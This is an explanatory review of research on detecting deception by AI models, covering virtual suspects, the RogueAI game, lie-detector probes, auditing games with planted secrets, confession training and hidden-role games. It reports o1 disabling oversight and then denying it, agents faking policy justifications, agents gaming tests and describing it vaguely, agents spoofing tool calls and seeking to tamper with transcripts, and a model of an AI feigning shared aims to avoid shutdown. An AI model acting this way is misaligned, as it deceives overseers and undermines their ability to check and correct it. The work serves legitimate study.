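UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones calling the test "a game about lying for the models". But the lying depends heavily on researchers' instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, note that models had passed only with an elaborate, researcher-written prompt, in English and with American participants. In May 2026, they ran their own test in Finnish, giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human players received and having it write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

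Segersven and Henttonen expected the judges to identify the model, partly because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and partly because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The researchers counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. That standard is easy to meet with so few games. Even if judges could pick out the human 60% of the time, a test of this size would usually not find a significant difference.

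The judges gave a reason after every question, 178 in all. In the 58 cases where they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, wrong choices outnumbered right ones by about 20. Casual Finnish was poor evidence of a human author because the model could imitate it. In the 73 cases where the judges relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, right choices outnumbered wrong ones by about 10.

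Even a judge who asks about memories can't check the answers. A machine that claims to have grown up in Tampere is lying, but the judge has no school register to consult. Questioning a program that plays a criminal suspect is closer to a police interview because the program has a past, stored in a database, which it may or may not reveal.

### A suspect with two stories

*Strategically Misleading the User* (Rato, Ravenet and colleagues, 2017) describes the Deceptive Virtual Suspect, a program whose author writes only the true story and which generates lies during questioning. In the test case, Peter Barker steals a necklace from a jewellery shop and travels to Silvermoon City to sell it to John Frey.

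*The Virtual Suspect Meets Alexa* (Baptista, 2020) describes how the program stores this story as a list of events. Each event has an action, a time and a place, and may also have people, objects, a reason and a manner. A marker shows whether the event really happened, and a score from 0 to 100 shows how incriminating it is. The program answers questions by searching the list like a database. If asked "When did John Smith go to the park?", it looks for events with that person and that place, and returns the time.

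Before the search, the question passes through three layers:

1. The theory of mind layer records what the question shows that the detective already knows. There is no point in lying about that.
2. The strategy layer checks how incriminating the true answer would be. It then chooses between telling the truth, hiding the information and lying.
3. The story layer prepares the lie. It can copy a whole event and alter the copy, change the details of one event, or replace a person or place everywhere in the story.

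The answer then goes back through the layers, and the first layer records what the detective has now heard. The program never changes the true story, so it always has both that story and the version it is telling.

Rato and colleagues give the example of a suspect who was with a murderer just before the crime. When the detective asks who was with him, the program copies the event and puts someone else in the murderer's place. It ranks possible replacements by how incriminating they are, how well they fit the context and whether the detective already knows about them.

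A questioner can exploit a weakness in the design. If the detective starts with an open question, the program can invent an answer. If she later brings up a detail that the answer can't explain, the program can adjust its story or return to the true one. The new answer fits what she knows but conflicts with its earlier one. Baptista notes that players could sometimes expose a lie just by asking the same question again later.

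In his master's thesis, *Virtual Suspect* (2016), Rato reports an experiment on when this program lied most. Participants who asked open questions before closed ones, as police do, made it change its story more often, which led them to notice the deception. This fits Hartwig's advice to get the suspect's account before revealing any evidence.

This is weak support, though, because the players chose from 13 prepared questions, only three of which asked for more than a yes or no. Peter Barker was also always guilty, so the experiment couldn't show how often players would have accused an innocent suspect. An innocent version of the program would have had nothing to hide and a perfect memory, so unlike honest people, it would never have changed its story.

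Baptista, Rato and Prada, in *Improving Virtual Suspect Interaction Using Alexa*, let people type any question to a virtual suspect. The researchers turned off the suspect's lying during development because they couldn't otherwise tell whether a "no" was a lie or a misunderstanding of the question. Players had the same difficulty with the finished version, in which the suspect lied again. In that version, the program handled only 65% of exchanges correctly. Its 16 players rated the experience lower than an earlier group had rated the honest version, and they complained that the lies weren't believable. Cortesao (2021) later reused the lying model in a spoken mystery game.

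Other virtual suspects focus on personality. Baptista describes one, built to train police officers, that would interpret "Confess, criminal!" as dominant and aggressive behaviour and might respond by looking sad and angry. In a test of another, similar to a Turing test, 24 people read transcripts of three interviews and judged whether a human or a computer had chosen the suspect's answers. They rated the program's choices much like a human's and better than random ones. This shows that the suspect was realistic enough to practise on, but not that practising on it makes anyone better at detecting lies.

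### RogueAI

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which the player questions two AI agents and decides which one to trust. The player knows that both are machines and that exactly one of them may lie. After the player reads a short case file, each agent answers up to four questions without seeing the other's conversation. The player then chooses which one to "shut off", and the game reveals whether the choice was correct.

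Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and differed only in their secret instructions. In one of the three cases, someone has sent an insulting email from a science festival's account. The instructions make one agent the culprit and allow it to lie. The other agent was doing routine checks and must always tell the truth. Both are told that the detective will shut off whichever agent seems guilty, so the honest one has as much reason to be persuasive as the culprit.

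The honest agent sometimes withholds information too. In a case about stolen bank passwords, it had accidentally shut down at the time of the theft and finds this embarrassing. Its instructions are to mention the shutdown only if the detective asks about that period, and a player could easily mistake this reticence for guilt.

### Why the two guards are easier

Candussio and colleagues compare their game to a well-known riddle in which two guards stand in front of two doors, one leading to safety and the other to danger. One guard always tells the truth and the other always lies. You may ask one question to find the safe door.

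The solution is to ask either guard which door the other would call safe, and then take the opposite door. If the left door is safe, the honest guard knows that the liar would say "right", and reports this truthfully. The liar knows that the honest guard would say "left", so he says "right" too. Either way you take the left door, without learning which guard is the liar.

If you wanted to identify the liar, as in RogueAI, one question would again be enough. You could ask either guard a question whose answer you already know, such as whether two and two make four. The liar would have to say no.

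Asking a question with a known answer fails if the liar is allowed to tell the truth. A RogueAI player can ask when the offensive email was sent, which is in the case file, and both agents can answer correctly. Asking what the other guard would say fails too. The honest agent can't see the other conversation and doesn't know what the other agent would say, and the deceptive agent can give any answer. Players tried questions of this kind in only 6.7% of sessions and were right in 57.1% of those, about as often as other players.

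Choosing when to lie also helps the deceiver more than lying at random. Suppose a guard lied in a random 30% of his answers. If you asked him four questions whose answers you knew, you would catch him lying at least once about 76% of the time. A guard who can choose will answer all four truthfully and lie only on questions you can't check.

### What happened at the festival

The researchers ran the game in Italian for three days at a science festival. Players started 467 games and finished 415. They identified the deceptive agent in 235 of the finished games, or 56.6%. This is better than guessing and unlikely to be luck over so many games, but it is close to the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging human strangers. Choosing between two respondents should be easier than judging one alone, so this comparison may overstate how well the players did.

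Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Most players asked both agents very similar questions, which didn't clearly help either.

Players accused an agent directly in 37.1% of games. They were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation lets the deceptive agent produce a convincing denial. Players may instead have made accusations when they had run out of ideas. A gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

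Players who asked about specific facts, such as times or access logs, did no better than those who didn't. Part of the reason is that, under the rules, both agents know everything in the case file, so the player has no equivalent of the fire alarm, evidence that the guilty party doesn't know about.

The email case contains one possible exception, because only the honest agent's printed instructions state that the attack would take exactly half an hour. A player who asked both agents how long it would take might have heard an exact answer from the honest agent and an improvised one from the other, but nothing in the case file suggested asking this.

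### A simple rule that beat the players

Candussio and colleagues then compared the wording of the two agents' answers, 2,269 in all.

| Average per answer | Honest agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8% of its answers and the honest agent in 16.6%, so a single hedged answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers combined the four measures in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two categories something belongs to, and it picked out the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. The strongest cue was how often an agent answered with a question, followed by hedging. Length was the weakest cue, but choosing the agent that used fewer words would still have been right 60.8% of the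 time, more often than the players were. The paper also describes the deceptive agent as less helpful, but the regression has no direct measure of helpfulness, and the closest it has is how often an agent answered with a question.

The researchers tested the regression by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the games into five groups and predicted the games in each group using a regression fitted to the other four. But every game came from the same festival, the same model and the same three cases, and the researchers had already compared the agents' wording across all the games. The 75.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate for another day at that festival. It doesn't show how well the regression would detect deception elsewhere.

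The comparison is also a little unfair to the players. Each time, the regression was trained on about 330 games labeled with the deceiver's identity. The players had no training and heard at most eight answers before they had to decide. People who had first studied a few dozen finished games might have noticed the questions too.

### Deception or instructions?

In all three cases, the deceptive agent is instructed to "divert" if the detective asks about the crime, and replying with a question is an obvious way to do that. In the email and password cases, the honest agent is instructed to explain anything it leaves out, which could make its answers longer. At least some of the differences the regression detects probably come from these different instructions about how to talk.

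The measurements don't connect these habits to lying, either, because the researchers labelled each answer by the agent's role. A true answer from the deceptive agent counts as deceptive, so the regression could predict the labels well even if the agent hedged only when telling the truth.

The cues still have some value, because human liars also have reasons to change the subject, and a deceptive AI agent might do so without anyone telling it to. But they would be very easy to remove. One more instruction to the agent, to answer directly and never ask questions, might be enough. Segersven and Henttonen removed length as a cue in a similar way when they told the model to match the human's answers. Automated lie detectors that learn from labelled examples can have the same weakness.

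Researchers could fairly easily test how much the instructions matter by telling the honest agent to deflect questions about something embarrassing and the guilty one to answer directly. If the regression then picked the honest agent, it would be detecting evasiveness, whatever the reason.

Candussio and colleagues have built AutoRogueAI, which wasn't used in the festival games but could provide a broader test. The player agrees on a setting with a narrator program, which then writes a new case and secretly decides what the deceptive agent will lie about and how. Its instructions specify deception that players can detect only in retrospect, so it would probably be harder for the players and the regression.

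## Language models questioned about their own lies

RogueAI's designers knew which agent was deceptive, but not which of its answers were lies. This matters when someone questions a language model about a particular answer, because models also make honest mistakes, often in the same confident tone. Researchers have to show that a false answer was a lie before they can say whether questioning exposed it.

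### Belief without a mind to read

A programmer can look up what Sarkadi's Deceiver believes, but a trained model has no list of beliefs to read. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knows the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false.

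Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for making the move that suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the target attacks and the signaller scores only 1. If it defends instead, the target assumes it is strong and doesn't attack, so it scores 2.

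The bluff is deception because it meets three conditions:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and score 3, so preventing an attack must be its reason for defending.
2. The target believes something false. It holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the truth.
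3. The signaller doesn't believe the false statement itself. This excludes a tennis umpire who calls a ball in because he misjudged where it landed.

The third condition doesn't require the signaller to believe the opposite. In the war game, the signaller knows whether it is strong or weak but defends in both cases, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its strength. The definition therefore also covers bullshit, in the philosophical sense, if the speaker wants the effect it has on the listener.

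*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) suggests testing this kind of belief by changing what the system observes and checking whether its behaviour changes. For example, if a sales program tells customers that a phone's battery lasts all day, a researcher can edit the battery figure in its product file. If the program repeats the claim whatever the figure is, it isn't reporting what it has read. If the claim changes with the figure, a false claim probably came from a wrong figure in the file.

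*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turned the three conditions into a program that checks an agent for deception in every possible situation. The program was used while training agents in two small games, rejecting any strategy that failed the check, and the agents learned the best honest strategy in both. The war game has only two situations to check, one for each type of signaller, but an open conversation has far too many. The check also requires exact knowledge of what each player wants.

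### How researchers label a lie

Experiments with language models use a simpler test for lying. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model gives the right answer under ordinary conditions. For example, if a model told to lie answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that counts as a lie if it normally answers Paris, but as an error if it normally answers Rome. The researchers also put invented facts in the prompt to ensure that the model had the right answer available.

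This test shows that the model can give the right answer in one conversation, but not that it believed that answer in another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex. A model told to play a character may similarly take on the character's beliefs.

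Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If some of the "lies" weren't lies, a detector may have been right not to flag them.

Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this restricts researchers to studying lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting. Tests therefore leave out the best-hidden lies, so detectors may look better than they are.

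### Asking about something else

GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that Pacchiardi and colleagues used most, never admitted it when they asked directly whether it had just lied. When they asked various follow-up questions, it maintained its lies in more than 80% of cases, although they had not told it to.

They therefore asked about other things. Their 48 yes-or-no questions were the same whatever the suspected lie was about. Some concerned lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others were simple factual questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest had no clear answer or were nonsense. The method then works as follows:

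1. Take a conversation that ends with the suspected lie and add one of the questions.
2. Record whether the model answers yes or no.
3. Return the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question.
4. Feed all the answers into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the model lied.

A detective can't do the third step, which stops the model from adjusting an answer to fit its earlier ones. Cross-examining an earlier copy of a debater has much the same effect in AI debate.

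The researchers trained the regression on 1,792 answers from GPT-3.5, half of which were lies it had been instructed to tell, and then tested it on other kinds of lies. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the regression scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 for random guessing).

| Type of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie, on new topics | Above 0.99 |
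| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of the smaller LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in a role with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The results in the first three rows are remarkable for a detector that has no information about the subject of the lie. The lies in the last two rows are closer to those a user might encounter, and the results are much worse. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", rather than just its answers, raised the last figure from 0.42 to 0.74, but a user who can see only the text doesn't have those probabilities.

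The detector seems to distinguish lies from errors, which contradiction tests usually fail to do. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still estimated a low probability of lying.

The detector seems to pick up whether the model is disposed to keep lying. Its estimates correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in later answers. It gave false alarms when the model had instructions to lie but hadn't lied yet, and it missed lies when someone had told the model to be truthful from then on. It might therefore miss a model that lies once to protect a secret and is otherwise honest.

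### One model cross-examining another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) took the method in *LM vs LM* from the courtroom. One language model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, may follow up on the answers, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The two can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is a goddess of marriage. The examiner concludes that the original claim was wrong.

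Cohen and colleagues quote the barrister's question "Were you lying then or are you lying now?", but their method targets factual errors rather than lies. The examinee has no reason to protect its claim, and it corrected itself about Hera as soon as the examiner asked, which a minister with a prepared position wouldn't have done.

On PopQA, one of four sets of test questions, ChatGPT's claims were right only 45.6% of the time. Another copy of ChatGPT examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two examinations went against it. It rejected 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. It must therefore have rejected about 15% of the true claims too, which made it about 5.6 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one. Asking the copy that made the claims whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false ones.

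Cohen and colleagues attribute some of this success to the follow-up questions. When GPT-3 played both roles on another set of questions, the version with three examinations had a combined precision and recall score of 78, compared with 68.3 for the version without follow-ups. A single examination with follow-ups scored only 68.5, so if the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, most of the gain came from repeating the examination.

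They also tested the examiners on false answers that models had given on instruction, which are closer to lies. With ChatGPT, the version that used three examinations rejected between 87% and 99% of these. However, every claim in this test was false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The examinee was also told only to answer questions about its claim, not to defend it.

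These failures resemble those in human interrogations. In a sample of 96 examinations, when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other wrong answer about 80% of the time. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and repeated this when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned several false claims that are consistent with each other. An honest examinee with consistent false beliefs is as hard to catch by contradiction as a well-prepared liar.

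### Tests with other kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, made the task harder by including several kinds of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes four of them. In the simplest, a model gives a wrong answer because it was told to. In the second, a user mentions a harmful purpose and the model claims not to know something it knows. In the third, the harmful purpose leads the model to choose a different answer from its usual one. In the fourth, the model claims the opposite of what it has consistently said about itself.

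Cooney and colleagues report that the unrelated-questions method did little better than chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings. Detectors that use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, also did little better than chance in many settings. The researchers also found some wrong labels in the data on users with harmful purposes, so some apparent failures there may not be real.

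They then ran their own comparison of detectors. Three of these don't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning:

- The unrelated-questions detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 fixed questions.
- The Apollo probe, named after the testing organisation Apollo Research, looks at activations while the model gives the answer under suspicion. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.
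- The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and looks at activations at the moment it says yes or no. What it says doesn't matter, so a denial can give it away.

The first test used about 5,000 trivia answers that models gave either honestly or falsely on instruction. The second used 13 models that the researchers had trained to keep a secret. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

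| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave untrained models one of the secrets as an instruction. The unrelated questions and the Apollo probe still did no better than roughly chance, so the models' training wasn't the main problem for these two methods. Both had been fitted to detect false answers about general knowledge, and denying a secret was apparently too different. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed secret, so training probably did cause the drop there.

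Across 31 models of very different sizes that lied on instruction, all the detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. It is unknown whether this also holds for models trained to keep secrets, because all 13 of those came from two closely related versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

Even the good results are too weak for some uses. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as being 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. On GLM 5.1, a large model, the best detector that used activations or answer probabilities reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If one answer in 100 were a lie, and the detector caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 9% of honest answers, about 9% of the answers it flagged would be lies. With the same balanced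 accuracy, if it caught 83% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, that share would be about 46%.

Small technical choices can also change the measured detection rate. Earlier research had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

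### Models with a planted secret

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or a secret, and another team tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper in 2025 on auditing models for hidden objectives, and researchers have since released sets of such models for others to practise on. These games are an unusually good test of questioning because the team that trained the model knows the right answer, while the model tries to hide it.

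Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that have seven kinds of secret between them. One model invents academic references when the subject is AI safety. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics, but only in English. Others believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and have learned to deny knowing the user's gender.

These models deny their secrets when asked about them, because the researchers trained them to. If you ask the model with the secret about a female user whether it thinks you are male or female, it says it has no information about your gender.

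Asking for a French translation works better. French marks the speaker's gender, so translating "I went to the bakery" requires a masculine or feminine form, and the model chose the feminine. On various similar questions that weren't in the training, models with a gender secret acted on it in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. Models with the mathematics secret reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

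The translation question is the kind of bluff that detectives use, since the model doesn't recognise it as a question about its secret. But a feminine form is much better evidence than a masculine one, because a model with no secret may well use the masculine by default. The people who wrote these questions also knew what the secret was. An auditor who doesn't suspect that gender is involved has little reason to ask for a French translation, and would have to try many ordinary tasks and look for anything odd.

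Reading the model's written reasoning revealed the most. Before translating, the model wrote that the user was female, and before denying that it knew, it wrote that it should deny knowing. Cooney and colleagues gave the reasoning and answers to GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged whether each model was lying and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They caution that this figure is partly an artefact, because they had removed training examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They did this to make sure the models held the belief, but it favours a judge that reads reasoning. They also didn't tell any model to keep its secret out of its reasoning.

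An auditor who can only talk to one of these models has to find the right indirect question. If the auditor can also read the model's reasoning, they can ask about the secret directly and see the decision to deny it there. Access to activations helped much less, and only when combined with a question.

### Asking an agent what it did

The trained secrets are artificial, but models also deny things they did on their own. In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of whether AI agents would scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal against their developers' or users' wishes. In some tests, OpenAI's o1 disabled a mechanism meant to oversee it. When the researchers asked why, it denied knowing anything about this, and when they asked again, it blamed a technical error. According to Futurism, it stuck to its denials in 99% of cases.

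These interviews revealed nothing new about what the model had done, because the researchers already had a record of its actions. They do show that a denial is weak evidence of innocence. If 99% of guilty models and all innocent ones deny an accusation, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which barely changes the probability of guilt. An admission would be very strong evidence, but a questioner would have to interview about 100 guilty models to get one.

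Later research has looked at what agents write about their actions during ordinary tasks. *The Agent Knew* (2026) covers customer-service tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models could change a customer's records. The agent told the customer something false before 26% of 227 changes that broke the company's policy. These false statements made the change look permitted, for example by saying that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agent never did this before the 667 changes the policy allowed.

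The zero follows partly from the definition, since a permitted change doesn't need a false excuse. It is still useful, because a booking time is easy to check. A supervisor who compares such claims with the records would find some of the violations without questioning the agent.

The same study found that open-weight agents, whose internals anyone can inspect, tended to give their false justifications after the action instead. These justifications were a useful sign of lying in some models but not others. Google's Gemma-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss rarely gave them, but were 11 to 23 times more likely to lie when they did. Meta's Muse Glimmer gave them in 43% of the cases where it knowingly broke a rule, and lied about 70% of the time whether or not it gave one.

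*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studies agents given tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 467 episodes, and in 454 of them (97%) the agent's reasoning showed that it knew what it was doing. In 163, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The models varied widely in how much they then told the user. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and reported the contradictory test in 238.

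Many of the cheating agents disclosed something, but in neutral terms. They might call the special case they had added a "calibration expectation", without admitting that it broke the specification. Like the suspected heretic's answers about the Roman Church, this description is hard to call false. To find out about the violation, a user would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the program follows the specification for every input.

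An agent can also admit what it did but mislead the questioner about why, so *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) scores admission and concealment of intent separately. The first score records whether the agent admits, in the answer the user sees, that it did the hidden act. Blaming someone else or discussing the subject in general doesn't count. The second records whether the agent makes its motive sound innocent. If an agent deletes a file on purpose and says it was an accident, it has admitted the act but concealed its intent, and a test that counted only admissions would classify it as honest.

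### Rewarding an honest answer

All these methods try to get information out of a model that may tend to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change that tendency. A confession is a second output that the model produces on request after its main answer. It lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed them, and mentions anything the model was unsure about.

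During training, one score rewards the main answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate score rewards the confession only for honesty and does not affect the main answer's score. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also earns the full reward for its confession. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar comparing this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

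In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and puts the number 12 or 18 after each sentence, as if it had counted. The first sentence is labelled 12 but has 11 words. In the confession, the model says it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so a model that misbehaved 5% of the time and never confessed would score only 5%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a more useful measure, which is how often the model confessed when it misbehaved. It did so at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests.

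The same article breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, where a model makes up information:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so some answers are missing. Among those in the table, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, which is far better than o1's record. But it also confessed after 21% of the answers without hallucinations. A confession therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, and more than one confession in five is false. When the model doesn't confess, the chance that it hallucinated falls from 44% to about 6%, so here the lack of a confession is quite good evidence that it didn't hallucinate.

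One experiment tested whether the model would learn to fake its confessions. OpenAI used a weak judge that the model could fool, both for the main answers and for the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier than inventing a coherent false one. Sklar and colleagues thought inventing support for a lie was generally no harder. The experiment favours OpenAI's view, although the model didn't have to defend an invented story against repeated questions.

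OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but it also shows a limit of the method, because a model can't confess to something it doesn't know is wrong, however it is questioned. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

A more serious doubt is whether confession training would work on a model with a goal to protect. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game in which an AI system is equally likely to share its human overseer's aims or not. The system gains 10 points if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if shut down, while acting on its own aims is worth only 1. The human shuts down systems that don't help. A system with different aims therefore helps anyway, scoring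 9 instead of −9, and the human can't tell from its good behaviour whether it shares their aims.

OpenAI's scheme removes the penalty for confessing during training but can't remove it afterwards, because developers want confessions so that they can find misbehaviour and act on it. A model that only repeats what training rewarded will go on confessing, but one that predicts the consequences of confessing and cares about them has the same reason to keep quiet as the system in the game. Some of OpenAI's tests were designed to provoke scheming, but confessing in a test doesn't show that a model would confess when it had something to lose.

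### Evidence from a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. The METR findings that *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites come from the agents' transcripts and don't show whether anyone also interviewed the agents. About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, which are faked records of the agent using a piece of software, and at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Transcripts are an investigator's best evidence for checking what an agent says about itself. If the agent can alter them, its answers may match the record because it falsified both, so the investigator needs a copy that the agent could never reach.

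## Language models questioning one another in games

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly work against the rest and try to avoid detection. When language models play one, the software running the game assigns the roles and logs every move and message, so researchers have a record that no player can alter. The rules give the secret team a reason to deceive, and the other players can question its members. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that a deceptive player has to keep up the deception through a whole conversation, which is harder than telling a single lie.

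Win rates reveal little about how well a model deceives, detects deception or asks questions. A werewolf can win because it lied well, because the villagers reasoned badly, or because an honest player kept quiet about something useful. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) therefore follows each game step by step, and other studies score the three skills separately.

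### Impostors who rarely lie outright

For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* between copies of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Crewmates win by completing tasks or by ejecting every impostor. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the sides are equal in number. Line-ups ranged from three crewmates against one impostor to five against three. When an agent reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

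The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive speech into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague wording that misleads while staying technically true). On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while the coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Most of the deceptive utterances (91.2%) were equivocations, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Falsification made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini couldn't classify the rest.

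Impostors won more games than crews, but deception doesn't seem to explain why. Neither the amount of each kind of deception nor the mix of kinds reliably predicted who won. Longer and more frequent discussions also made little difference. Crews that ejected more players, however, won more often.

Some of the equivocation may be ordinary vagueness, since the paper also reports these labels for crewmates, who have no role to hide. About 98% of what the agents said was a directive, such as a suggestion to check a certain room next. A suggestion is neither true nor false, so the other players can't contradict it later. Speech act theory also counts questions as directives, and Milkowski and Weninger didn't count them separately. We therefore can't tell whether a pointed question like "Which room were you in?" would have forced the impostors to tell more outright lies.

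### Can the villagers tell?

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) measured the detection of deception one statement at a time in the game Werewolf. Two werewolves choose a victim each night and pretend to be villagers during the day. The other six players include a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. After each public statement, the speaker privately marks whether it was deceptive, and the other players judge whether it was. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won 10.

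When a player flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also marked it as deceptive 71–73% of the time (the flags' precision). Overall accuracy was only 52%. The precision is hard to judge because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the base rate. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, while its results section reports 324 statements, 69.4% of them deceptive.

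Only the higher base rate fits the other figures. If 31% of statements were deceptive, a player who trusted every statement would be right 69% of the time, and flagging statements would raise that accuracy if the flags were usually correct. At a base rate of 69.4%, a player who flagged every statement would have 69.4% precision and accuracy. The models' flags were barely more precise than that, and their accuracy was much lower.

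Players flagged 60.1% of the werewolves' statements and 49.8% of the villagers', a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. They flagged the seer even more often than the werewolves, probably because a seer who waits for more evidence before revealing what it knows seems to be hiding something. The labels are also doubtful. Villagers marked 107 of their own 150 statements as deceptive, which suggests the models counted a lot of ordinary caution as deception.

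A newer study, *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), found that when a DeepSeek model was at least 95% confident in a flag, it was right at least 99% of the time. But deception in that study largely followed from a player's role, so an observer that correctly guessed the role could usually tell whether the player was being deceptive.

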